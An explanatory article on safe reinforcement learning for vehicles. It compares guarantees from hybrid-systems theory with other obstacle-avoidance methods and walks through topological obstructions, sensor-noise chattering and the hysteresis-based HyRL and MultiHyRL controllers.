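# Safe reinforcement learning for vehicles with guarantees from hybrid-systems theory, compared with other methods of obstacle avoidance

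## What would it mean to guarantee that a learned driver avoids obstacles?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error, using a numerical score as feedback. Engineers use it to train controllers for cars, drones and other robots. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules that the controller must follow while it pursues a high score. For a vehicle, the most important rule is not to hit anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Potok, 2018) uses a definition in which the rules may apply during training, after it, or both.

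Some of the strictest work in this area uses hybrid-systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change both continuously and in sudden steps. A computer-driven car is such a system because its position varies smoothly, while its decisions, such as whether to pass on the left, switch abruptly. Researchers can use the theory to prove statements about every motion that a mathematical model of the car allows. How useful such a proof is depends on exactly what is proved and for which model.

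### Learning by trial

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. The state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed and the positions of the obstacles. The observation is the part of the state that sensors deliver, usually with errors. The agent responds with an action, which for a car is typically a steering angle and an acceleration. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

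Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, since a manoeuvre that pays now may end in a crash five seconds later. de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, write this discounted return from time step k as

G_k = R_{k+1} + γR_{k+2} + γ²R_{k+3} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The policy should maximise the expected value of this sum. Some algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjust the policy directly and make actions that turned out well more probable. Others, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), learn an estimate of the return that each action will bring and then take the action with the highest estimate.

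*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained with PPO to drive every car in thousands of nine-second traffic scenes taken from recordings of real roads. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for each collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. At first the cars moved at random and crashed constantly. After two billion training steps, which took a day, 99.81 per cent of the cars reached their goals in 10,000 scenes not used in training, and 0.44 per cent collided.

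### What good test results leave open

Those results are good, but they are averages. Under this scoring, if a policy fails in one run out of a thousand, colliding once and never arriving, its average drops from 1 to 0.99825. Removing that failure during training would raise the average very little, and the average doesn't show where the failure occurs. In the same test, 896 of the 10,000 scenes contained at least one car that collided, left the road or did not arrive.

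Average results also apply only to the kinds of situations in which they were measured. Cornelisse and colleagues took 13 scenes that the policy had solved perfectly and moved the goals behind the cars. The share of cars that reached their goals fell from 100 to 53.5 per cent, and 10 per cent collided. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those scenes brought arrivals back to 100 per cent, but developers can make such a repair only after they have found the weakness.

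In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen report a larger gap. They trained drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using a method similar to that of Gigaflow, an earlier system that had covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. On standard routes in the CARLA simulator, their drivers scored about 30 points, compared with Gigaflow's 93. This was not an exact replication, because the networks were about ten times smaller and the training map was different, but it suggests that we can infer little about similar policies from one policy's mileage figure.

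Testing on real roads does not solve the problem either, because it would take too many miles. If a car causes a death with probability p in each mile, independently of all other miles, it drives n miles without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For us to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the car's rate is below p, this probability must be at most 5 per cent, so the car must drive roughly 3/p miles without causing a death. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from a RAND Corporation study. That study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take existing test fleets tens or hundreds of years.

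The strength of evidence from test miles also depends on the kind of driving and on how failures are recorded. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that repeated driving on quiet highways adds less and less evidence per mile. Salako and Muhammad (2026) find in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that even a cautious analyst can end up dangerously optimistic when the log shows that a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

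A car's possible states form a continuum, and any test programme visits only finitely many of them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that random testing therefore cannot provide sufficient evidence, however many simulated miles it covers. Inferring how the car behaves between tested states requires extra knowledge, such as a proven limit on how much its behaviour can differ between nearby states. A neural network does not come with a useful limit of this kind, especially where a small shift in position changes "steer left" to "steer right".

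### Hybrid systems and invariant sets

A proof has to be about something, and here it is about a hybrid system. In the standard notation a hybrid system consists of four items, H = (C, F, D, G), which together govern a state z:

ż = F(z) while z is in C,
z⁺ = G(z) when z is in D.

Here ż is the rate of change of z, and z⁺ is its value just after a jump. De Priester and colleagues use a simple model of a car that moves forward at constant speed 1 and sideways at a rate u between −1 and 1, with an obstacle between it and its target. The controller also stores a logic variable q, which is 0 for passing on the left and 1 for passing on the right, and uses a separate learned policy, π₀ or π₁, for each. The state is z = (x, y, q), where the coordinates x and y are continuous and q is discrete.

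- The flow map F gives the continuous motion: x grows at rate 1, y changes at the rate that π_q prescribes, and q stays as it is.
- The flow set C contains the states in which this motion may go on, here those where the car is on ground that suits the current value of q.
- The jump map G gives the sudden change: q flips from 0 to 1 or back, and the car stays where it is.
- The jump set D contains the states in which a jump may happen, here those where the car has strayed off the ground that suits q.

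If the regions for "left" and "right" overlap, the controller sticks to its decision until the car has moved some distance, which is called hysteresis.

Describing how such a system evolves requires both the time t and the number of jumps so far, j, so z(3.2, 1) is the state after 3.2 seconds and one jump. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form in which F and G return sets of possible values instead of single values. One model can then include all the motions that an unknown road surface or a gust of wind might cause.

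In this framework, safety is a property of sets of states. Jirwankar and colleagues call a set K forward pre-invariant if every solution that starts in K remains in K. They call it forward invariant if, in addition, every such solution that cannot be extended continues without end. Without this addition, a model could satisfy the definition merely because its solutions break off after a tenth of a second, at a state where it can neither flow nor jump. Even the stronger definition allows solutions that cover only a finite time, because infinitely many jumps within that time also count as continuing without end.

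These definitions apply once the controller is fixed. While the action is still to be chosen, the goal is to find an invariant safe set, which is a set of collision-free states that the vehicle can always stay within under some choice of control. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at motorway speed has not yet collided, but its state is in no invariant safe set because no control can prevent the crash.

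Such a set is useful in practice because it reduces a claim about the whole future to a check on one step. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain the induction in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If the vehicle starts inside the set, and every action it takes leads only to states inside the set, then a safe action is available at the next step, and so at every later step.

### Four claims that often run together

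"The car avoids obstacles" can mean at least four things.

Safety means that the vehicle never collides. A parked car satisfies it.

Liveness means that the vehicle eventually reaches its target. Control theorists usually prove a stronger property, asymptotic stability, which means that a vehicle that starts near the target stays near it and converges to it. If the stability is global, the vehicle converges from every permitted starting point. In *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021) list forward invariance of the obstacle-free region and global asymptotic stability of the target as separate goals, and prove that their controller achieves both. Formal-methods researchers call the combined task "reach-while-avoid". Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* with a vehicle that has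 to reach a region without touching the obstacles on its way.

The drivers that Sisask and colleagues trained show that driving can be safe but useless. Some pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards them. Their car and the oncoming one braked in time, but then neither moved again. A method that guarantees only safety may produce this outcome, because stopping is often the easiest way to avoid a collision.

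Robustness means that safety and liveness still hold despite errors of a stated size in the sensor readings or the vehicle's motion. A system can be safe and live without being robust. *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part I)* (2018) gives a small example in which every undisturbed solution that starts in the upper half of a disc stays there, but arbitrarily small disturbances let some solutions escape. De Priester and colleagues found the same kind of fragility in a learned policy that steered the car around the obstacle from most starting points. When the car started straight in front of the obstacle, a little noise in the measured position led to a crash.

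The last kind of claim is probabilistic. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety: the controller always satisfies a constraint, satisfies it with at least a stated probability, or is only encouraged to satisfy it. Krasowski and colleagues observe that most research on safe reinforcement learning belongs to the lowest level.

At the middle level, the probability of safety can refer to each decision or to the whole trajectory. A car that decides twice a second makes a thousand decisions in a little over eight minutes. If each is safe with probability 0.999 and failures are independent, the chance that all thousand are safe is about 37 per cent. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore uses a stricter constraint, which requires a high probability that the agent stays in the safe set over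 the whole trajectory. Another common formulation limits the expected total of violations, which is looser again because many clean runs can offset one terrible one.

For all four, it also matters when the claim begins to hold. The cars in the experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues crashed as they learned to drive, which does no harm in a simulator. Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if its hard guarantee already holds during training, and they leave out work that only verifies a finished policy.

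### What every proof assumes

Suppose the vehicle obeys ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), w), where x is now the whole state of the vehicle, e is the measurement error and w stands for disturbances such as wind or wheel slip. A guarantee of robust safety then means, roughly, that for every starting state in K, every error no larger than ε and every disturbance no larger than w̄, the state remains in K for all time.

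Testing cannot justify the words "for every" in the theorem, and those words cover only the starting states, errors and disturbances that the theorem names. The car may still crash, without contradicting the theorem, if the true vehicle does not follow f, if a reflection throws the distance reading off by more than ε, or if the camera misses the obstacle. Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees throughout the field can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation.

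Krasowski and colleagues name two conditions for hard guarantees. The agent must observe the state with bounded precision, and the model must be conformant, meaning that it covers everything the real system might do that affects safety. A conformant model can be crude. It may replace detailed tyre physics with a range of possible decelerations, provided the range is wide enough. A wider range makes the method more conservative, so it forbids more actions that would have been safe. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) also lists accurate models and a tolerance for conservatism among the requirements for hard safety.

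The guarantee needs a separate assumption about other road users, because no controller can prevent every collision that somebody else causes. Krasowski and colleagues note that, in practice, researchers weaken the goal to "passive" or "legal" safety, under which unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count against the vehicle.

Researchers disagree about how much this conditionality matters. Samari and colleagues think that accurate models are often unavailable, and that those that exist are either too simple or too complex to use. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* goes further and argues that one cannot expect the same assurance for autonomous vehicles that mathematical models provide for traditional critical systems. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful. They rate formal methods above both simulation and road tests for coverage of possible scenarios, but below both for realism,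 though these ratings are their own judgement. The pessimists seem to have the better case for an entire vehicle in city traffic, but a short list of checkable assumptions may be enough for a narrower question, such as whether a car can still stop before an obstacle it has detected.

### A car and a stationary obstacle

That narrower question can serve as a running example. A car travels along a straight road at v = 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle d metres ahead. It can brake at B = 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s². Its controller chooses an action every T = 0.5 s and holds it until the next choice.

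The braking figure is realistic for a dry road. Sisask and colleagues gave their simulated vehicles friction coefficients between 0.7 and 1.3, which permit total accelerations of about 6.9 to 12.8 m/s². The car in the example has no room to steer, so it cannot reach a target beyond the obstacle, and safety is the only remaining goal.

At full braking the speed falls by 5 m/s every second, so the car stops after v/B = 2 s. Its average speed over that time is 5 m/s, so the braking distance is v²/2B = 10 m.

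### The methods

Two approaches take their guarantees from hybrid-systems theory. One uses switching with memory to protect a learned policy against sensor noise. The other uses proofs in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for hybrid systems, and monitors that enforce them while the learner runs. The alternatives are reachability analysis, which computes the states a vehicle can reach; barrier functions, which constrain motion near the edge of a safe set; reward shaping, which includes safety in the reward; shields, which block or replace unsafe actions; and model-predictive control, which replans a short stretch of motion at every step.

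## Why can a well-trained policy fail in front of an obstacle?

Extra training fixed the self-play drivers once somebody had found the scenes they could not handle, but it cannot fully fix the weakness that de Priester and colleagues found directly in front of an obstacle. A vehicle on open ground can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, so the starting points that lead to one side must somewhere border those that lead to the other. Along that border, a policy that reacts only to the current observation stalls, hits the obstacle, or depends on an error-free sensor. Control theorists had proved this for controllers in general years before anyone demonstrated it in learned policies.

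### Why continuous steering leaves a gap

A car moves forward at constant speed towards an obstacle that covers the sideways positions from −0.5 to 0.5. If its policy is continuous, meaning that a slight change in position never makes the action jump, then the sideways position at which the car reaches the obstacle varies continuously with its starting position. A network that outputs a steering angle is normally continuous. If a start at 1 brings the car to 0.8, safely past on the left, and a start at −1 brings it to −0.8, safely past on the right, then by the intermediate value theorem some start in between brings it to 0, the middle of the obstacle.

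A policy can escape this argument by always passing on the left, but this no longer works if the vehicle may start anywhere around the obstacle. The proof for that case uses the shape of the whole free space. Jongeneel and Moulay credit the key result to the mathematician Eduardo Sontag in *Topological Obstructions to Stability and Stabilization*.

1. Let φ(t, p) be the position at time t of a vehicle that starts at p. If the policy is continuous and nowhere infinitely steep, φ is continuous in both t and p.
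2. Suppose the target is asymptotically stable. Its basin is the set of all starting points from which the vehicle converges to it.
3. Compress the endless journey into one unit of time by setting H(s, p) = φ(s/(1 − s), p) for 0 ≤ s < 1, and let H(1, p) be the target. H is continuous even at s = 1, because stability keeps vehicles near the target once they have come close to it.
4. H therefore shrinks the whole basin to a single point without ever leaving the basin. Mathematicians call a set that allows this contractible.
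5. The plane with an obstacle removed is not contractible. A loop of string around a post cannot shrink to a point on the ground without passing through the post.
6. The basin therefore cannot be the whole free space. From at least one starting point, the vehicle never settles at the target.

The theorem does not establish how many starting points fail, and a good design can make them very rare. *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* (Koditschek and Rimon, 1990) constructs navigation functions for spaces with ball-shaped holes. Such a function is like a smooth landscape with its lowest point at the target and its highest ground along the edges of the obstacles, and the vehicle always moves downhill. The textbook section *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* requires the downhill paths to reach the goal from all starting points except a set of measure zero,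 which in the plane means a set without area, such as a line. A vehicle that starts on such a line runs into a saddle point, where the ground is level but falls away on both sides, but a vehicle placed at random has zero probability of starting there.

Even when the set of starts to avoid is only a line, a vehicle that starts close to it lingers in front of the obstacle. Near a saddle, a small sideways deviation y₀ grows roughly as y₀e^{λt} for some rate λ, so it takes about ln(Y/y₀)/λ seconds to reach a useful deviation Y. Jongeneel and Moulay add that with disturbances, even arbitrarily small ones, the set of starts to avoid no longer has measure zero. A trained network may also fall well short of the best case, since the theorem allows a whole region of starts from which the vehicle stops in front of the obstacle and stays there.

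### A sharp choice needs a perfect sensor

A discontinuous policy can avoid this failure. A policy that steers left whenever y ≥ 0 and right whenever y < 0 never steers straight ahead, and with perfect measurements it can bring the vehicle to the target from any starting point. A DQN policy is also discontinuous, even though its network is continuous, because it picks the action with the highest estimated return, and that action changes abruptly where the estimates for two actions cross.

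Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues proved in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that measurement errors can defeat such a policy. Let M be the dividing set between the two choices, and let ε be any error bound, however small. For every start within ε of M, there is a sequence of measurement errors, none larger than ε, under which the vehicle can stay within ε of M for as long as it remains in the region under study. That region may be the ground in front of the obstacle, which the vehicle must leave to avoid crashing.

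The theorem applies to continuous policies too. In one simulation, Sanfelice and colleagues steered a vehicle downhill on a landscape with an obstacle at (1, 0) and the target at (3, 0). Without noise, the vehicle reached the target from two starting points close to the axis. They then designed measurement errors that made the saddle point attractive, and a vehicle that started off the axis at (0.824, 0.1) moved to the saddle point instead of the target.

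Mayhew and Teel (2011), in *On the topological structure of attraction basins for differential inclusions*, connect the two kinds of failure by showing that if a discontinuous policy stabilised the target robustly, so would some smooth differential equation. The hole in the free space rules out such an equation, and therefore a robust discontinuous policy too. This obstruction does not depend on learning, and it also causes some stalls with barrier functions and some failures of model-predictive control.

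Unlike the controllers in the theorem, real controllers hold each action for a moment before taking another reading. Sanfelice and colleagues acknowledge that this gives some robustness. If, between readings, the vehicle moves more than ε away from the dividing line, the next error is too small to make it appear back on the wrong side. However, the decision interval then has to suit the errors, a drawback that Prieur, Goebel and Teel note in earlier work on sampled controllers in *Results on robust stabilization of asymptotically controllable systems by hybrid feedback*. A long interval also makes the vehicle slow to react to everything else.

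### Critical points and chattering

For a given policy, the states on the border are the critical points. de Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *MultiHyRL*, define them by splitting the state space into two parts, M₀ and M₁, which together cover it and meet only in a set M\*. The states in M\* are critical if there is a distance δ > 0 such that every z in M\* has

- a state z₀ within δ of it from which the vehicle stays strictly inside M₀ at all later times, and
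- a state z₁ within δ of it from which the vehicle stays strictly inside M₁ at all later times.

In front of an obstacle, M₀ might contain the states from which the vehicle goes round clockwise, and M₁ those from which it goes round counterclockwise. The theorem of Sanfelice and colleagues has a stricter condition, that there are pairs of states, one from each set, arbitrarily close together. The search procedure in *MultiHyRL* approximates this condition. It simulates the policy from pairs of points on opposite sides of a trial point, keeps the trial point if the two paths diverge by more than a threshold, and repeats the test with a smaller δ.

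A vehicle near a critical point can start to chatter. *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) gives a simple example. A vehicle moves along a line and should stop at either of two targets, at −1 and 1. If z is its position, one policy sets its velocity to −1 − z and the other to 1 − z. A supervisor picks the policy with the higher estimated return. Near the middle, that is the policy whose target is closer, so the critical point is 0. The supervisor reads the position every 0.05 seconds, with an error that alternates between +0.3 and −0.3.

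Suppose the vehicle starts at −0.02 and the chosen policy acts on the same faulty reading. The first few decisions are then:

| Time (s) | True position | Reading | Chosen target | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.020 | 0.280 | 1 | 0.720 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | −0.284 | −1 | −0.716 |
| 0.10 | −0.020 | 0.280 | 1 | 0.720 |
| 0.15 | 0.016 | −0.284 | −1 | −0.716 |

Each command undoes the one before it, so the vehicle stays near the middle. With correct readings it would have gone straight to −1. By the same arithmetic, the errors can also gradually draw a vehicle that starts further away, at 0.25, towards 0. De Priester and Sanfelice include this pull in their definition of a critical state, in which two policies look equally good, and following either one raises that policy's estimated return and lowers the other's. A wrong choice therefore carries the vehicle back to the border.

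On the line, chattering only prevents arrival. If a car also moves forward at constant speed, chattering makes its sideways movements cancel out as it approaches the obstacle.

### What happened to PPO and DQN

The claim that learned policies have this weakness comes from two simulations in *Hysteresis-Based RL*. In one, de Priester and colleagues used PPO to move a point around a circle to a target at angle zero. A circle is a loop, so it is not contractible, and the obstruction arises even without an obstacle. The trained policy moved the point clockwise from the upper half and counterclockwise from the lower half. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, the point reached the target from a starting position in each half, but when it started exactly opposite the target, it was still close to that position after four seconds.

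In the other simulation, DQN steered the car from the previous section by choosing among five sideways speeds. The noise was again 0.1, now in the measured sideways position. A car that started at y = 0.15 passed the obstacle on the left, one that started at y = −0.15 passed it on the right, and one that started at y = 0 drove into it. The critical points lay around x = 0.4 on the centre line.

*MultiHyRL* tests a more realistic policy, which controls the vehicle's forward speed and turning. It observes the distance and direction to the target and a small black-and-white overhead image of the vehicle's surroundings. De Priester and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for five million steps around a single obstacle, then tested it from many starting points in settings with eight and ten obstacles. They spaced the obstacles so widely that the image never showed more than one, which kept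 the task close to the one in training.

Even without noise, the vehicle stalled in front of an obstacle from a few starting points. De Priester and colleagues attribute this to the policy's continuity, as the topological argument would suggest. They then added errors of 0.2 in position, or 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) in heading, or smaller errors in both. The errors changed sign every 0.05 seconds, as often as the controller took a reading. With these errors, the vehicle stalled from many more starting points.

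These experiments establish that the failure occurs in trained policies, but they provide little evidence of how often, because both papers plot individual paths and give no failure rates. A rough bound is possible for the DQN car, whose road is 3 units wide. If an error of 0.1 can trap only cars within 0.1 of the centre line, and starting positions are spread evenly across the road, at most about 7 per cent of cars are at risk.

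### Why an attacker can use it

Someone who tampers with a vehicle's observations would normally have to distort them badly, for instance by hiding the obstacle, but near a critical point a small error is enough. The error only has to make the policy switch between steering left and steering right at every reading, although either would be fine if the vehicle kept to it. The signal in *MultiHyRL* does this on a fixed schedule, so an attacker who used it would need to know when the controller takes its readings but not where the vehicle is.

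The attack works only if the vehicle is already near the border and the error is large compared with the distance it travels between readings. De Priester and colleagues falsify only the position and heading, then draw the image as it would look from the false position. They do not consider blurred or otherwise distorted images. Their attack therefore resembles a false satellite position more than a doctored camera picture, and it does not show that an attacker could produce the right sequence of errors through a real camera.

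### Why harder training does not remove it

Developers often make policies more robust through adversarial training, which exposes them to harmful disturbances as they learn, or worst-case training, which maximises the return under the most damaging disturbance allowed. Both methods change the weights of a function that still maps the current observation to an action, and the theorems cover every such function, whatever its weights. De Priester and colleagues therefore argue that neither method can remove the obstruction. Their experiments compare their method only with ordinary PPO, so this claim is supported by the mathematics and not by a test of adversarial training.

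A larger network than the ones in *MultiHyRL*, which have 32 neurons per layer, does not help either. More neurons allow a steeper transition from "steer left" to "steer right", which can narrow the strip in which the vehicle stalls when there is no noise. But a steeper transition also makes the policy more like the discontinuous one, which can fail when there are sensor errors.

Training can still reduce the damage. It may move the border to places where vehicles seldom start, or teach the policy to brake whenever the reading doesn't clearly show which side is correct, although the vehicle then stalls instead of risking a collision.

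### How far the argument reaches

The topological argument applies only when the free space has a hole. A car parked against a wall does not create one, because traffic can pass it on only one side. The same is true if the rules of the road forbid passing on one side and the vehicle always approaches from the same direction. The argument applies most strongly to robots, drones and boats in open surroundings, and less to a car in a marked lane.

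The noise theorem describes the worst case, in which some sequence of small errors holds the vehicle at the border. Most sequences may not. Suppose a car moves sideways at speed 1, takes a reading every 0.05 seconds, and misreads its position by 0.2 in a random direction each time. Within 0.2 of the border, it moves left or right with equal probability, so its sideways position follows a random walk in steps of 0.05. Starting from the centre, it needs on average (0.2/0.05)² = 16 readings, or 0.8 seconds, to leave this zone. With alternating errors of the same size, it would never leave. Random noise thus tends to delay the choice of a side, which matters only if the car reaches the obstacle before it has chosen.

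Randomness in the policy might help in a similar way. PPO learns a probability distribution over actions, and a vehicle that samples from it may escape a stall. In *MultiHyRL*, however, the vehicle always takes the mean action, so it can't escape this way. The PPO policy in *Hysteresis-Based RL* samples its actions, according to the paper's description, but the point on the circle still got stuck. Random actions are also a weak defence against an attacker who can see the vehicle's true position, since the attacker can respond to each escape by reporting the opposite side.

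Memory changes the problem more fundamentally, because a recurrent network carries a hidden state from one decision to the next and could use it to average out alternating errors or learn to keep to its choice. But Jongeneel and Moulay point out that adding continuous internal variables to a controller does not remove the hole, because the combined space of positions and internal values is not contractible either. A recurrent policy whose hidden state varies continuously and always starts at the same value must therefore still fail from some starting positions. These experiments do not show how well a recurrent policy would resist noise near those positions, because the PPO and DQN policies had no hidden state.

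Adding discrete memory to a controller is enough, in principle, to restore robustness. In *Hybrid Feedback Control and Robust Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems*, Prieur, Goebel and Teel (2007) prove this for any system that can be steered to its target from every permitted state and kept near the target if it starts nearby. For every such system, there is a controller with a logic variable that does both despite small measurement noise, actuator errors and outside disturbances.

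## How does switching with memory make a learned policy robust to noise?

Prieur, Goebel and Teel proved that a robust controller with a logic variable exists, but engineers still have to build one from a trained neural network. In 2022, de Priester and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called Hysteresis-Based RL (HyRL). It finds the border where a trained policy switches from passing the obstacle on one side to passing it on the other, trains a separate policy for each side, and uses a stored decision to select between them. Two later methods extend the idea to many obstacles and to policies whose borders are hard to locate. All three can stop a vehicle from wavering between two routes, but none comes with a proof that the vehicle will avoid collisions.

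### The seven steps of HyRL

1. Train a policy on the whole state space with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or DQN.
2. Find the policy's critical points M\*.
3. Split the state space along them into two parts, M₀ and M₁.
4. Treat the policy as two policies, π₀ on M₀ and π₁ on M₁.
5. Starting near the critical points, simulate the motion under π₀ backwards in time for T seconds, and add every state this reaches outside M₀ to M₀. Call the extended part E₀, and build E₁ from M₁ and π₁ in the same way.
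6. Train π₀ again on E₀ alone, and π₁ on E₁ alone.
7. Join the two policies with a logic variable q, which is 0 while π₀ is in charge and 1 while π₁ is.

The fifth step creates the hysteresis. Near the border, π₀ drives the vehicle away from it, so running time backwards takes the vehicle across the border. The added states are those from which the manoeuvre of π₀ would bring the vehicle into M₀ within T seconds. Once both parts have been extended in this way, they overlap in a strip that contains the critical points.

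The second round of training starts from the first network and is easier, because neither policy has to learn an abrupt change from left to right. De Priester and colleagues expect it to take no longer than the first round, so the whole procedure should take at most about twice as long as ordinary training, not counting the search for critical points.

The result is a hybrid system with state (ξ, q), where ξ is the state of the vehicle, f is the model of its motion and S is the set of all permitted states:

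C = (E₀ × {0}) ∪ (E₁ × {1})
F(ξ, q) = (f(ξ, π_q(ξ)), 0)
D = ((S ∖ E₀) × {0}) ∪ ((S ∖ E₁) × {1}), including the boundaries
G(ξ, q) = (ξ, 1 − q)

This generalizes the earlier car example, with E₀ and E₁ as the regions where q = 0 and q = 1 are suitable. Together they cover S, so when the current value of q is unsuitable, one flip always gives a suitable one. In the strip where the regions overlap, q keeps its current value.

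The same position can now lead to a left or right turn, depending on q, so the argument against memoryless policies no longer applies to the combined controller. It also does not apply to π₀ or π₁ separately, as long as E₀ and E₁ have no hole. On a circle, for example, E₀ and E₁ are arcs, which are contractible, unlike the circle itself.

### The point on the circle

In the first experiment of de Priester and colleagues, where the plain PPO policy got stuck, the target is at angle 0 and the critical point is at π. The two parts are M₀ = [0, π], where the policy moves the point clockwise, and M₁ = [π, 2π), where it moves the point counterclockwise. With a horizon of T = 0.5 seconds, backward simulation extends them to

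E₀ = [0, 1.13π] and E₁ = [0.87π, 2π).

At the top speed of 1 radian per second, the extension would be 0.5 radians (0.16π) in half a second. The actual extension is 0.41 radians (0.13π), presumably because the first policy moves the point more slowly near the critical angle, where its output has to change sign. The overlap is about 0.82 radians (0.26π) wide.

Suppose the point starts at π with q = 0, and each reading is wrong by up to 0.1 radians. The first reading is then at most 1.03π, well inside E₀, so q stays at 0 and the point moves clockwise. Later readings are on average further from the edge at 1.13π. If q starts at 1, the point moves counterclockwise for the same reason.

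De Priester and colleagues tested five starting angles between 0.75π and 1.25π, with both initial values of q. Under the same noise signal, the PPO policy got stuck when the point started at π, while HyRL brought the point to the target. From 0.9π and 1.1π, the direction the point took under HyRL depended on the initial q.

The arcs also meet at the target but do not overlap there, so noise can still flip q. This should do little harm, because each policy pushes the point back towards the target from its own side.

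In the second experiment, the DQN car again hit the obstacle when it started in the middle of the road. With HyRL, the car passed the obstacle when it started in the middle or at sideways positions of ±0.055 and ±0.15, whichever side q initially selected.

### How wide the overlap must be

De Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the largest measurement error ε. Their car could pass on either side from the starts at ±0.055, depending on q, so they infer that the overlap is at least 0.11 wide. Since this exceeds ε = 0.1, they conclude that the car is robust. This condition, which also appears in *MultiHyRL*, is too weak if errors can point in either direction, because two successive readings can then differ by 2ε while the vehicle stands still.

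Neither paper contains the following calculation. Let the strip run across the road from y = −w/2 to y = w/2. While q = 0, the car steers left, towards larger y, and q flips to 1 when the reading of y falls below −w/2. While q = 1, the car steers right, and q flips back to 0 when the reading rises above w/2.

- A flip from 0 to 1 at the true position a requires a − ε < −w/2, so a < ε − w/2.
- A flip back at the true position b requires b + ε > w/2, so b > w/2 − ε.

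Together these give b − a > w − 2ε. But after the first flip the car steers right, so b cannot be greater than a. If w is at least 2ε, the two requirements contradict each other and the flip back cannot happen. If w is smaller, errors alone can cause both flips.

In one example, w = 0.11 and ε = 0.1, so the strip is wider than ε but narrower than 2ε. The car moves sideways at speed 1 and takes a reading every 0.05 seconds. It starts at 0.025 with q = 0.

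| Time (s) | True position | Reading | q after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.025 | −0.075 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | −0.075 | 1 |
| 0.15 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0 |

Every reading falls outside the strip on the wrong side, and the car makes no progress to either side, despite its memory. The interval between readings helps slightly because the car moves 0.05 between them, so this pattern can occur only if w is below 0.15, rather than 0.2.

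The successful runs in the paper do not contradict this, since 0.11 is only a lower bound on the width of the strip and the noise may not have followed the worst pattern. The overlap on the circle is 0.82 radians, well above the required 0.2. The test signal in *MultiHyRL* switches between +ε and −ε, so ε is half the range between the lowest and the highest error. A width of ε would suffice if ε were the full range. The error is 0.2 along each axis, or 0.28 in total, so successive readings can be 0.57 apart in the least favourable direction.

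A wider strip also requires an earlier decision. Suppose the obstacle covers the sideways positions from −0.5 to 0.5, and the car moves forward and sideways at speed 1. At a distance L from the obstacle, the car can still pass on the left only if y is at least 0.5 − L, and on the right only if y is at most L − 0.5. It can pass on either side within a strip of width 2L − 1, which is at least 2ε only if L is at least 0.5 + ε. With errors of 0.1, the car must settle on a side at least 0.6 before the obstacle instead of 0.5. No choice of E₀ and E₁ can help a car that starts in the middle, less than 0.6 from the obstacle.

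### Many obstacles

With several obstacles, each has a border in front of it, and training new policies for every arrangement would be impractical. MultiHyRL (de Priester et al., 2024) trains on one standard scene, with an obstacle at (−2, 0) and the target at (0, 0), and reuses the result for all other obstacles. It adds a second logic variable, λ, which is the index of the obstacle the vehicle is currently passing. The first variable, q, still selects the side, with 0 for clockwise and 1 for counterclockwise.

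For obstacle number λ and side q, the controller has a region E_{q,λ} of positions. The flow set is the union of all combinations E_{q,λ} × {q} × {λ}, and the jump set contains everything else. Two kinds of jump can occur:

- If the vehicle is still in the territory of obstacle λ but on ground that suits only the other side, q flips.
- If the vehicle has left the territory of obstacle λ, λ changes to an obstacle whose territory it is in. Where several territories overlap, the controller picks one at random.

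In an example with four obstacles, a vehicle at (−3, 5) has to pass obstacle 1 clockwise. If λ is 3, it jumps to 1, and if q is 1, it jumps to 0. At (1.5, −1.5), a vehicle that has passed obstacle 1 may switch to obstacle 2, 3 or 4.

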